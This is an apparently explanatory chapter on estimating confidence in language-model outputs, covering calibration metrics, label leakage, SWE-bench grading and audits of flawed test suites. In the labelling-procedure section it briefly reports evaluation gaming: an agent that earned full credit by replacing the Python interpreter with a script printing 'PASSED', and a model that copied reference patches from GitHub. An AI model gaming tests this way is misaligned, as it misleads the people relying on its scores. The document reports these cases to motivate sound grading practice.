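# Test Results, Tool Outputs and Verifier Scores in Confidence Estimation for Language Models

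## Test results as features and as labels

Large language models write programs, edit software and answer questions, and some of their output is wrong but looks correct. A confidence estimator is a rule or model that gives a probability that a particular output is correct. People and automated systems can use this probability to decide what to do with the output. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy under which a software team might accept high-confidence code after a light review, read medium-confidence code carefully, and reject the rest or change the prompt. Similarly, an automated system can deliver the output, try again, pass the case to a person, or abstain.

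A language model receives a task *x*, such as a request for a function, and produces an output *y*, in this case the function. Features are the information the estimator may use to make its prediction. The label *z* marks the output as right (1) or wrong (0) and is used to train or test the estimator. Training means finding a rule *g* whose predicted probabilities, *p* = *g*(features), fit the labels as well as possible.

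*How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (Grotov and Malykh, 2026) gives a complete example for a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands in a loop. A much smaller model reads the agent's recent text and assigns a probability to each piece of it. The features are fifty numbers that summarize this reading, and the label records whether the agent's next piece of code ran without raising an error. A logistic regression, which is a weighted sum mapped to the range from 0 to 1, turns the features into *p*. If *p* is above a threshold, the code runs. Otherwise, the agent plans again, and the system abstains after a set number of retries.

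Test results can enter such a system as features or as labels, and an estimator is worthless if its builder mixes the two up.

### One program and two sets of tests

Take a task from MBPP+, a collection of short Python problems with many tests each: decide whether a list of words follows the same pattern as a list of letters. Red, green, green follows a, b, b. Red, green, blue does not. Suppose a model writes this:

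```python
def same_pattern(words, letters):
    pairs = set(zip(words, letters))
    return len(set(words)) == len(set(letters)) == len(pairs)
```

The function counts the distinct words, the distinct letters and the distinct word-letter pairs, and returns True if the counts agree. Its one mistake is that it never compares the lengths of the two lists, and Python's `zip` stops at the end of the shorter one. Given the words red, green and the letters a, b, b, it finds two distinct words, two distinct letters and two distinct pairs, so it returns True when the right answer is False.

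Before delivering the program, the system can ask the model to write tests for the task and run the program on them. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) scores programs this way and reports that it takes about three seconds per problem. The self-generated tests might include the two examples above and a pair of empty lists. They might even include lists of unequal length, such as red, green, red against a, b, c, a, a. The program gets that one right by luck, because two distinct words cannot match three distinct letters. It therefore passes all ten tests, and the share of tests passed is a feature.

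Hidden tests are tests that neither the model nor the estimator can access. They are available for the training data because someone assembled a larger test suite in advance. The program fails a hidden test that pairs two words with three letters, so its label is 0.

The estimator can learn from many such records how often a program that passes all its own tests is correct. If 80% of these programs are correct, the estimator assigns 80% confidence to a new program with a perfect score, without needing hidden tests for it.

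A real model failed this task in much the same way. In *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, Cho and Sun (2026) split the tests for each problem into 30 visible ones, which the system could consult before release, and 70 hidden ones. A model with 7 billion parameters made ten attempts at the pattern task, all of which passed 29 of the 30 visible tests but failed the hidden suite. Of 170 high-scoring failures collected from other tasks, 24 had a perfect visible score.

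This also happens outside small puzzles. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) found that 5.6% to 18.8% of programs for security-sensitive Python tasks that passed every visible test failed a hidden one, depending on how the model had used the visible tests. Tests that a model writes for its own code can also inherit the blind spots of the program's author or require a wrong answer, as *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) points out. If a model didn't account for unequal lengths when it wrote the function, it may well leave them out of the tests too.

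### Correct in fact, correct when run, and probably correct

The pattern program was wrong before anyone ran it, because a correct program does what the task asks on every input. For most programs, nobody can try every input. Cho and Sun accept that this kind of correctness is "not available in an absolute sense" and use the 70 hidden tests as a proxy for it.

Executed correctness is a weaker property that a test suite can establish. It means that the output, when run, did what the checks require, so it always depends on which checks are used. The pattern program has it under its own ten tests but not under the hidden ones, and hidden suites have gaps and errors too. Checks can also require much less than the task does. Grotov and Malykh's label required only that the code run without an error. On a benchmark of real software repairs, their gate cut the share of steps that raised errors from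 21% to 15%, but the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 49% to 44%. A new plan did not always lead to a completed task, and the gate also blocked some steps that would have worked.

Proxy correctness is a sign that tends to accompany being right, such as overlap with a known answer, approval by a judge (a language model prompted to decide), or a maintainer merging the change. Spiess and colleagues compared one proxy, an exact match with the original code, with test results. They used single lines that GPT-3.5, now an old model, had filled in across open-source projects. About half of the lines that passed the tests did not match the original line, and 6.89% of the exact matches failed because some tests gave different results from one run to the next.

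The estimator predicts whichever notion of correctness produced its labels. A confidence of 90% means a 90% chance of getting label 1, so anyone relying on it should know the criterion for that label.

### Measuring an estimator on ten outputs

Suppose a model writes one program for each of ten tasks, along with ten self-generated tests per program. Hidden tests later label five of the programs correct. Estimators A and B both use the share of self-generated tests that a program passes. Estimator C does not use that share and always gives the base rate, which is the overall share of correct programs.

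| Self-generated tests passed | Outputs | Correct by hidden tests | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 5 | 4 | 90% | 98% | 50% |
| 7 of 10 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 95% | 50% |
| 2 of 10 | 3 | 0 | 10% | 90% | 50% |

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency: of the outputs given 80%, 80% should be right. Estimator A gives 90% to five outputs of which 80% are right, so it is overconfident there by ten points. (Five outputs are far too few to show this in practice. The arithmetic is the same for five thousand.)

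**Expected calibration error** (ECE) is the average of these gaps over groups of similar confidence, weighted by group size. A's three gaps are all 0.10, so its ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.10. B's gaps are 0.18, 0.45 and 0.90, so its ECE is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.45.

**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the probability and the 0-or-1 outcome, so lower is better. For A, the four correct outputs at 90% contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one contributes 0.81. The two outputs at 60% contribute 0.16 and 0.36, and the three at 10% contribute 0.01 each. The sum is 1.40, and the mean over ten outputs is 0.14. A natural baseline is always giving the base rate *r*, which scores *r*(1 − *r*), here 0.25. The Brier skill score is the fraction by which an estimator improves on this baseline, which for A is (0.25 − 0.14) / 0.25 = 0.44.

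**AUROC** is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Five correct and five wrong outputs make 25 pairs. Each of the four correct outputs at 90% scores higher than four wrong ones and ties with the fifth, which gives 4 × 4.5 = 18 points. The correct output at 60% scores higher than three wrong ones, ties with one and scores lower than one, which adds 3.5. A's AUROC is therefore 21.5 / 25 = 0.86.

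| Estimator | ECE | Brier score | Skill score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.43 | −0.72 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

B ranks the outputs exactly as A does but is badly calibrated. Whether the poor calibration matters depends on how people use the scores. In selective prediction, a system accepts an output only when its confidence is above a threshold. Coverage is the share of outputs it accepts, and risk is the error rate among those. With a threshold of 80%, A accepts five outputs, one of them wrong, while B accepts all ten, five of them wrong. With a threshold of 97%, B accepts the same five as A. A builder with labelled data can find that threshold, so the ranking is enough for an accept-or-reject gate. Calibration matters when a person reads the score directly, because they can't make the same correction when they see "90%"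 beside a program that failed eight of its ten tests.

Good calibration does not guarantee good ranking either. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, arguing against treating selection as the next step after calibration. Estimator C is the extreme case, since its ECE is perfect but its scores do not distinguish any output from any other.

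This also happens in real results. In Grotov and Malykh's comparison, a constant guess had the best ECE, 0.008, against 0.024 for their trained estimator. The Brier score ranked them correctly, with 0.101 for the estimator and 0.129 for the constant. Rescaling, which refits confidence numbers to observed outcomes, can give a poor signal an equally low ECE. An ECE reported alone can therefore be misleading, which is why *CALIBER* (2026) also reports AUROC and the Brier score.

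### Why the same tests cannot do both jobs

If the same tests supply both the feature and the label, the estimator can simply recover the label's definition. For example, suppose the feature is the share of hidden tests passed, and the label is 1 exactly when that share is 100%. Training then finds the rule of giving 100% confidence if every test passed and 0% otherwise, which produces an ECE of 0, a Brier score of 0 and an AUROC of 1. But the estimator cannot be used on a new task, because there are no hidden tests from which to compute the feature. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) describes this general fault as direct label leakage and notes that such a model cannot work on new data that lack the label.

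The other way is to take the label from the self-generated tests. This version is more dangerous because it can run on new tasks. The estimator learns the same rule and gets the same perfect scores, and it assigns 100% confidence to the faulty pattern program. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) classifies this as feature-to-target leakage, where the target is built from the features.

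The rule performs worse when tested on the ten outputs above, with self-generated tests as the feature and hidden tests as the label. It assigns 100% to five outputs, one of which is wrong, and 0% to the other five, one of which is right. ECE and the Brier score both rise from 0 to 0.20, and AUROC drops from 1 to 0.80. These results are worse than estimator A's on every measure, though both estimators use the same tests. Estimator A could learn from its labels that an output can pass all its self-generated tests and still be wrong, whereas the leaky estimator had no such examples.

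*Code Is More Than Text* keeps its official tests separate from its self-generated ones because the signal would otherwise be "trivially perfect by construction". With the two separated, and for programs written by the openly available model Qwen3-14B, the share of self-generated tests that a program passed reached an AUROC of 0.82 on one standard set of programming problems and 0.73 on another.

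Partial leaks are harder to notice because they don't produce a suspiciously perfect score. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, added a random category to ordinary data tables and replaced each category with the average outcome of its rows, including rows from the test set. Each test row's own label was therefore part of its feature. This useless feature raised AUROC by 5.87 percentage points when categories had about two rows each, and by 0.61 points when they had fifty. Leakage between two test suites should similarly increase with the share of cases they have in common, although Sharma's experiments did not involve programs.

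Hidden tests can also leak to an estimator in less obvious ways. If a system keeps revising a program until the hidden tests pass, the tests have influenced the output, so Liang and colleagues ran their hidden tests only once, after all revision had stopped. They also divided tests by the kind of behaviour tested, because two tests with slightly different inputs can be effectively the same. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave the agents that estimated success read-only access to the code so that they could not see test results.

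### Signals that need no execution

Running an output requires a safe environment and something to check, and many outputs are not programs. The alternative that takes the least computation is token probability. A language model writes in tokens, which are pieces of words or code, and assigns each one a probability. The average, product or geometric mean of these probabilities over the output can serve as a confidence score. A related signal is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

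Token probabilities measure how likely the text is, not whether the program works. Spiess and colleagues found that when GPT-3.5 filled in lines of code with an average token probability above 90%, only 52% of those completions passed their tests. Failing programs can even have higher probabilities than passing ones. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) measured an average of 0.956 on one small model's failing programs and 0.943 on its passing ones, on a benchmark where it rarely succeeded.

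Stated confidence is the number a model gives when asked how sure it is, and it tends to be too high. Kaddour and colleagues asked agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex to review finished patches for 100 software tasks. The average estimate of success was 73%, while the actual success rate was 35%. The estimates were also poor at ranking successful patches above failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.58. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a more recent model, GPT-5.6-sol, gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90–100. On the questions without added clutter, those answers averaged 98.5% confidence and 82.9% accuracy. Models differ widely, however. On the multiple-choice questions of *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Brier scores ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was if anything underconfident, to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

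Measuring agreement between samples requires several attempts at the same task. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) calculates confidence as the fraction of answers that are the same, so seven matching answers out of ten give a confidence of 0.7. Answers are harder to compare when they are code, because two correct sorting programs may share hardly any lines.

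Rathnasuriya and Yang tested 17 scores of these kinds on four code models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two benchmarks. The best score for each of the eight model-benchmark pairs had an AUROC between 0.598 and 0.696, and no score was best for all eight. *Code Is More Than Text* reported higher AUROCs for the larger Qwen3-14B. Averaged over four benchmarks, token entropy and agreement between sampled programs each reached 0.728, and the share of self-generated tests passed reached 0.763.

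## Labelling outputs by running them, and checking the labels

Each AUROC above compares a score with a label, and for code the label usually comes from running the program against hidden tests. Two builders can get different labels from the same tests and program, because the container, the network connection and leftover files all affect the result. The tests can also be wrong, and audits in 2026 found faults in a large share of the best-known suites.

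### The labelling procedure

Many of these labels come from SWE-bench, a collection of real repairs to twelve open-source Python projects. Each task begins with a GitHub issue reporting a fault or missing feature. A developer resolved the issue with a patch, a set of code changes, and submitted tests with it. The model receives the issue and the code from before the developer's patch, then writes its own patch without seeing the tests.

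OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups of hidden tests. **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the old code and pass with the developer's patch, so they check the repair. **Pass-to-pass tests** pass before and after that patch, so they check that a patch has not broken anything else. The label is 1 only if every test in both groups passes.

To produce a label, a builder can follow these steps:

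1. Save the model's work as a patch and apply it to a fresh copy of the task's container, an isolated environment with the code and its libraries already installed.
2. Cut off the network and set limits on processors, memory and time.
3. Restore any test files the model has edited and add the hidden tests.
4. Run both groups of tests, recording crashes and timeouts separately from failed tests.
5. Repeat the run from the same starting state and set aside any output whose verdict changes.

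Two controls show whether the set-up works at all. The developer's own patch (the reference patch) must get label 1, and an empty patch must get label 0.

The fresh container prevents a simple form of cheating. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Its original grading code ran the tests in the container the agent had just used. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a scripted agent that received full credit without changing any source code, by replacing the Python interpreter with a script that prints "PASSED". Network access also allows cheating. One frontier model had copied reference patches from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and without access to GitHub it solved only 237 of those tasks.

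Cutting off the network can also cause errors. Some Go programs download libraries when their tests start. If the container holds only the libraries that the reference patch needs, a correct patch that uses a different version of a library cannot be built. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, picked tasks at risk of this. Of 15 patches that had passed before, 6 failed every run in such a container and passed every run once the libraries they needed were available.

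The rule for labelling timeouts should be fixed in advance, because a timeout can come from an endless loop in the program or from an overloaded machine. Dan and colleagues found a test runner that started up to 128 parallel workers on small test files and then crashed without running a test. Ding and colleagues allowed each run four processors, 8 gibibytes of memory and an hour, and counted runs that exceeded the time or memory limit as unfinished rather than failed. A builder who wants to label endless loops as wrong can do so when the reference patch finishes well within the time limit and the model's patch repeatedly exceeds it.

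Repeated runs are meant to catch flaky tests, which pass or fail at random on unchanged code. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites research that attributes 2–16% of test failures in large software projects to flakiness. Ding and colleagues found a smaller problem when they reran 1,929 archived evaluations of coding agents on SWE-bench tasks. In 23 cases, all six reruns contradicted the archived verdict. Seven of those 23 disagreements disappeared on a second machine, so even six identical results can depend on the machine.

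### What a pass certifies

The weakest check is whether the output runs, which is the label Grotov and Malykh used for their coding agent. In *CausalVerify*, Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to write statistical analyses estimating a treatment effect on 100 synthetic datasets, each with a computed reference estimate. Of the 426 analyses that ran without an error, 66 failed verification (15.5%, 95% confidence interval 12.1–19.2%). In 40 of these, the estimate was off by more than half of the reference value, and the other 26 gave no usable estimate. With a stricter tolerance of 10%, the failure rate rises to 27.2%.

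How well a successful run predicts that an analysis will pass verification also depends on the model. Of the analyses that ran, 35 of Kimi's 45 failed verification, while 98% of Claude Sonnet's passed. Agreement between models doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. On one task in an earlier trial, models from two vendors both returned an estimate of 5.075, but the reference value was 1.428.

Passing a test suite shows more, namely that the output behaved as required on the inputs in the tests. Passing a strengthened suite, with added tests aimed at likely mistakes, shows the same for more inputs. The pattern program from the previous section passes a suite of equal-length lists but fails once someone adds a test with lists of different lengths, red, green against a, b, b.

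A machine-checked proof is the most thorough check because it covers every input the specification allows, but it shows only that the program meets the specification. If the specification for a sorting function requires the output to be in order but doesn't require it to contain the same elements as the input, a function that always returns an empty list can be proved to meet it. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that planted faults of this sort in the proofs for twelve short programming tasks. Some specifications were too weak, some proofs were about a different program from the one delivered, and some misdescribed how the programming language behaves. The prover accepted all twelve faulty packages along with the twelve sound ones.

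### False passes and false fails

A test suite can make two kinds of mistake. A **false pass** is a wrong output that passes, and a **false fail** is a correct output that fails. The share of correct outputs that pass is *t*, so the false-fail rate is 1 − *t*. The false-pass rate, *f*, is the share of wrong outputs that pass.

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 programs are correct, and that *t* = 0.98 and *f* = 0.15.

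| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 588 | 12 | 600 |
| Wrong | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| Total | 648 | 352 | 1,000 |

Of the 648 programs that pass, 588 (91%) are correct, and of the 352 that fail, 340 (97%) are wrong. The measured success rate is 64.8% but the true rate is 60%, and an estimator trained on these labels will learn the higher figure.

In general, if *r* is the share of correct programs, the chance that a passing program is correct is

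*rt* / (*rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

The reliability of labels from the same tests therefore depends on which model wrote the programs. With a weak model that gets only 20% right, 196 correct programs and 120 wrong ones pass, so a program that passes has a 62% chance of being correct. With a strong model that gets 95% right, nearly every program that passes is correct, but about 19 correct programs fail alongside some 42 wrong ones, so almost a third of the 0 labels are mistakes.

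A builder who knows *t* and *f* can also calculate the true success rate from the measured pass rate *q*, using the formula (*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*). Here that is (0.648 − 0.15) / (0.98 − 0.15) = 0.60. This corrects the average but does not show which individual labels are wrong.

Real errors tend to cluster by task, though this arithmetic might suggest that they fall on programs at random. If a test requires something the task doesn't mention, nearly every correct patch for that task fails, while the tests for another task may have no such fault. An overall *t* of 0.98 can therefore be an average over many tasks with sound tests and a few whose tests reject nearly every correct patch.

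### Tests that reject correct work

Developers wrote the tests in SWE-bench to check their own patches. One task involves a report that a function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignores a setting called `copy`. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers chose in a discussion the model cannot see.

To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks in 2024. Three of them rated each task, and OpenAI used the most severe rating. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI removed 68.3% in all and released 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

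That screening missed a good deal. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, those that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and a further team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

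- In 35.5%, the tests enforced a detail of the implementation. One test file for the code checker pylint imports a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so any patch without a function of that name fails at once.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. A patch to the mathematics library sympy had fixed three issues, and the task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
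- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, about 16% of the whole set, which is a lower bound because the audit left out 362 problems.

Such tests also make some passes misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled from the release notes of the web framework Django that a later version had introduced a parameter called `edit_only`. The tests required this parameter but the task did not mention it, so a label of 1 on that task reflects the model's memory more than its programming ability.

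OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, after an audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents that could run the tests reviewed the flagged tasks, then a researcher did, and they judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers independently reviewed each flagged task, and they judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. This includes tasks that wrongly pass solutions as well as tasks that wrongly fail them. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the fault the engineers chose most often was tests that check too little.

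Dan and colleagues then revised the benchmark, repairing 391 tasks and discarding 89. Together these make up 66% of the set, more than twice OpenAI's estimate. The two figures are closer than they look, because 228 of the repaired tasks had defects in the grading set-up, and for nearly all of these the team changed only such things as the script that runs the tests. Another 21 tasks fell under "miscellaneous". The remaining 231 tasks, or 32% of the set, had tests that were too strict or too lenient, instructions that contradicted the tests or gave the answer away, or grading faults that the team could not repair.

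Their repair method is a useful model for anyone who maintains a test suite. If a hidden test checked behaviour that the instructions left out, an engineer added it to the instructions. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, then wrote a solution from the revised instructions alone. The team kept the change only if this solution passed the hidden tests.

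Training data has the same problem. SWE-Gym's tasks are built like those of SWE-bench but are meant for training agents. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two language models read every condition in SWE-Gym's fail-to-pass tests and flag those that might reject a correct fix. For each flagged condition, an agent wrote a patch that followed the task but differed from the reference patch in that one respect, and then ran the tests. By this procedure, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) had a test that rejects correct work. Language models still decided which alternative patches were reasonable. Two of the researchers checked 45 flagged conditions without knowing the verdicts, and for 33 of them both judged that the task did not specify what the condition required.

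Repairs provide better evidence that the faults were real. After the team added the missing requirement to a task description, a small model succeeded in an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts. On unchanged tasks, its number of successes did not rise. In one case, adding one sentence raised the number from zero to seven.

### Tests that accept wrong work

Researchers first studied false passes on small problems. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EvalPlus project of 2023 added 80 times more tests to HumanEval and MBPP, two standard collections of short Python tasks. The pattern task comes from MBPP+, one of the resulting collections.

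Tests for whole software projects have similar gaps. One SWE-bench task asks for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The reference patch first converts other values, such as whole numbers, to text. The original test uses a text password, so 25 patches by AI agents passed without this step.

Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified. They first generated tests for lines of code that the existing tests never ran. Then they had a language model write plausible but wrong patches that still passed, and generated tests to catch those patches. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

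Strengthened tests can be too strict. The researchers read the results and found that new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the reference patch. They corrected these tests before computing the 19.8%. Excluding the 53 tasks leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%.

*UTBoost* (2025), an earlier method, caught far fewer wrong patches. It reports 92 that had passed on SWE-bench Verified, and its tests rejected only 105 of the 11,041 newer patches, or about 1%. Any such count depends on how thoroughly the auditors checked, so a low count is weak evidence that a test suite is sound.

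Many false passes come from unrequested code. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), 36.4% of the certainly incorrect patches were wrong because of faulty extra changes. Fail-to-pass tests do little to catch these errors because they mainly check the reported issue.

A later audit, *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined patches one at a time. It gave an agent the task description, the reference solution and a passing output. The agent looked for requirements that the output might violate and wrote a test for each. A test counted only if the reference solution passed it and the output failed it. A second agent then judged, from the task description alone, whether the task really required what the test checked. This procedure refuted 1,545 (34.4%) of 4,487 passing outputs from frontier models on five benchmarks.

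The refuted share ranges from 7.6% to 53.6% across benchmarks, but it is a share of the passing outputs, so it is not the same as *f*. The last column gives an estimate of *f* from the published counts, which is the number of refuted outputs divided by the number of all wrong outputs (the refuted ones plus those that failed the original tests).

| Benchmark | Outputs | Passed | Refuted | Refuted, as share of passes | *f* |
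|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 85 | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 25% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 79 | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 23% |

The differences almost vanish, with roughly a quarter of the wrong outputs passing the tests in each benchmark. A pass on SWE-bench Verified is more trustworthy than one on DeepSWE mainly because the models solved more of its tasks, not because its tests are better at catching mistakes. The calculation assumes that every output that failed was wrong, which is doubtful for SWE-bench Verified in particular. If half of its 195 failures were correct, *f* would be about 38%.

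The refutations are not certain either. In a variant that takes less work, Yao and colleagues reused each new test on all outputs for the same task. On three of the benchmarks, this refuted 1,863 outputs, compared with 1,265 in the one-by-one audit, which confirmed only half of the 1,863. They attribute most of the disagreement to vague task descriptions, which can make an output right on one reading and wrong on another.

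Zhang and colleagues found the same uncertainty in SWE-Gym. Under a strict rule, which counted a patch as wrong only if a script exposed a regression, 26.1% of 1,854 passing patches were wrong. For another 37.3%, at least one of the two language models did not consider the patch correct, but nobody had shown it to be wrong.

### Patches that maintainers would not merge

Maintainers may reject a patch that works. In a March 2026 study, four active maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by AI models as if deciding whether to merge them. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, all of which are now old. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. They were not told which patches were written by humans.

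Only 68% of good human work was accepted, so the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. The adjusted rates were still, on average, 24 percentage points below the models' test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

These gaps do not measure *f*, because the maintainers rejected patches for several reasons. Some patches did not resolve the issue or broke other code, and a patch that passed the tests despite such a functional failure is a false pass. Other patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. An estimator trained on merge decisions will therefore predict a mixture of functional correctness and code quality. The decisions are also noisy. If a previously merged human patch counts as correct, the maintainers' own *t* was only 0.68.

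The maintainers also checked for false fails by reviewing 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%), compared with the 59.4% that OpenAI had reported a month earlier for the same benchmark.

Both findings can be true because they come from different samples. OpenAI audited problems that a model kept failing, and impossible tests are more common among such problems. The 27 issues came from a pilot and a later check and were not chosen for their difficulty. In one sample of SWE-Gym tasks, 74% of those that a small model never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with only 20% of those that it sometimes solved.

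The two audits also covered different questions. OpenAI's engineers checked whether the tests could reject a correct patch, while the maintainers checked whether the tests had wrongly rejected the particular patch under review. A patch can be wrong even when the tests are unfair. A maintainer may also turn down a working patch for its style, and the false fail then goes unnoticed.

The sample is also small. If the 27 issues were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for one in 27 would run from 0.1% to 19%, which includes the 16% that OpenAI's audit implies for the whole benchmark. It would be a mistake to take 3.7% as the false-fail rate of SWE-bench Verified, or 59.4% as its share of flawed tasks.

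### Auditing a test suite

Some checks are practical to run on every task. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 267 tasks from existing agent benchmarks, with valid and invalid solutions to each, and screened the grading programs. They ran each program twice to see whether its verdict changed. They made sure that the examples would expose a grader that accepts everything, rejects everything or accepts only the reference solution. They also disabled each condition of the program in turn; if no verdict changed, the examples were not testing that condition.

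This screening removed 45 tasks, 35 of them because a bug in the code that read the test results had counted skipped tests as passes.

A related technique, mutation analysis, plants small faults in a correct program and counts how many the tests catch. *CodeAssay* (2026) uses it because the more common measure, the share of code lines that the tests execute, is only weakly related to how many faults the tests find. A second author who had not written the tasks also reviewed the tests, and the number of conditions checked for 135 tasks grew from 814 to 1,242.

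Where no hidden tests exist, a model can write the checker, but such checkers often reject valid solutions. Yin and colleagues tested this on the 222 tasks that remained. Each of 19 models received a task description and its environment and wrote a program to decide whether a solution is valid. The checkers rejected 79–96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21–70% of the valid ones. In the records analysed, 88–96% of the false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task.

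One such checker, written by GPT-6 Astra for a banking task, omitted a harmless look-up from its list of permitted operations. It rejected all nine valid solutions. The model had tested the checker on a solution of its own that did not use the look-up, but even that solution had never passed.

Labels from such a checker can look more accurate than they are. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, with *t* = 0.674 and *f* = 0.054. Applied to the 1,000 programs above, these rates give 426 passes, of which 95% are correct, compared with 91% for the original tests. But 196 correct programs fail, making up a third of all failures, and a builder who inspects only the passes will not see them.

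An audit should therefore sample passes and failures separately. Suppose a builder has the 648 passes and 352 failures from the worked case but does not know how many of each are mislabelled. Experts examine 100 of each and find 9 wrong programs among the passes and 3 correct ones among the failures.

Scaled up, that makes about 58 wrong and 590 correct programs among the passes, and about 11 correct and 341 wrong ones among the failures. The estimates are then

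*t* = 590 / (590 + 11) = 0.98 and *f* = 58 / (58 + 341) = 0.15.

The scaling is necessary because failures make up half of the sample but only about a third of the programs. Without it, pooling the experts' 200 verdicts would give *t* = 91 / 94 = 0.97 and *f* = 9 / 106 = 0.08.

These estimates are rough. The 95% interval for nine in 100 is 4% to 16%, which puts *f* between 0.07 and 0.24. The interval for three in 100 is 0.6% to 8.5%, which puts *t* between 0.95 and just under 1. (Each range assumes the other sample's estimate is exact.) If the experts cannot decide whether some programs are correct, the builder can compute both rates twice, counting all the undecided programs as correct the first time and as wrong the second.

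An audit that finds no failures still leaves the true failure rate uncertain. Ding and colleagues tested 59 accepted Go patches with the network cut off, and none failed. If the patches are independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 4.95%, at 95% confidence. Lowering this limit to 3% would take 99 patches without a failure. But the 59 patches came from only 25 tasks, and patches for the same task tend to fail together. Counted by task, the limit is 11.3%, so testing one patch on each of 100 tasks is more informative than testing ten patches on each of ten tasks.

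## Labelling answers that cannot be run

No test suite can run an answer to a history question. A builder has to label it another way, such as by comparing it with a human-written reference answer or a source document, or by having a language model judge it. The resulting proxy label has a *t* and an *f*, like any test suite, but its mistakes often follow a pattern. For example, some proxies reject nearly every long answer, and an estimator trained on their labels can learn to measure length instead of correctness.

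### One question and three answers

How many episodes did season 14 of the television series *Grey's Anatomy* have? In an example from *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025), the reference answer is "24 episodes" and the model's answer is "23 episodes". Here it is as answer B, between two correct answers:

- A: "Twenty-four."
- B: "23 episodes."
- C: "The fourteenth season, which began in September 2017, had 24 episodes in total."

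Exact match gives label 1 only if the answer and the reference are the same text, usually after a program has removed capitals and punctuation. It hardly ever accepts a wrong answer unless the reference is wrong, but it rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) gives the example of "NE Patriots" for "New England Patriots".

ROUGE measures word overlap. The variant ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has *k* words, the answer *m* and the reference *n*, then

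precision = *k* / *m*, recall = *k* / *n*, and F1 = 2*k* / (*m* + *n*).

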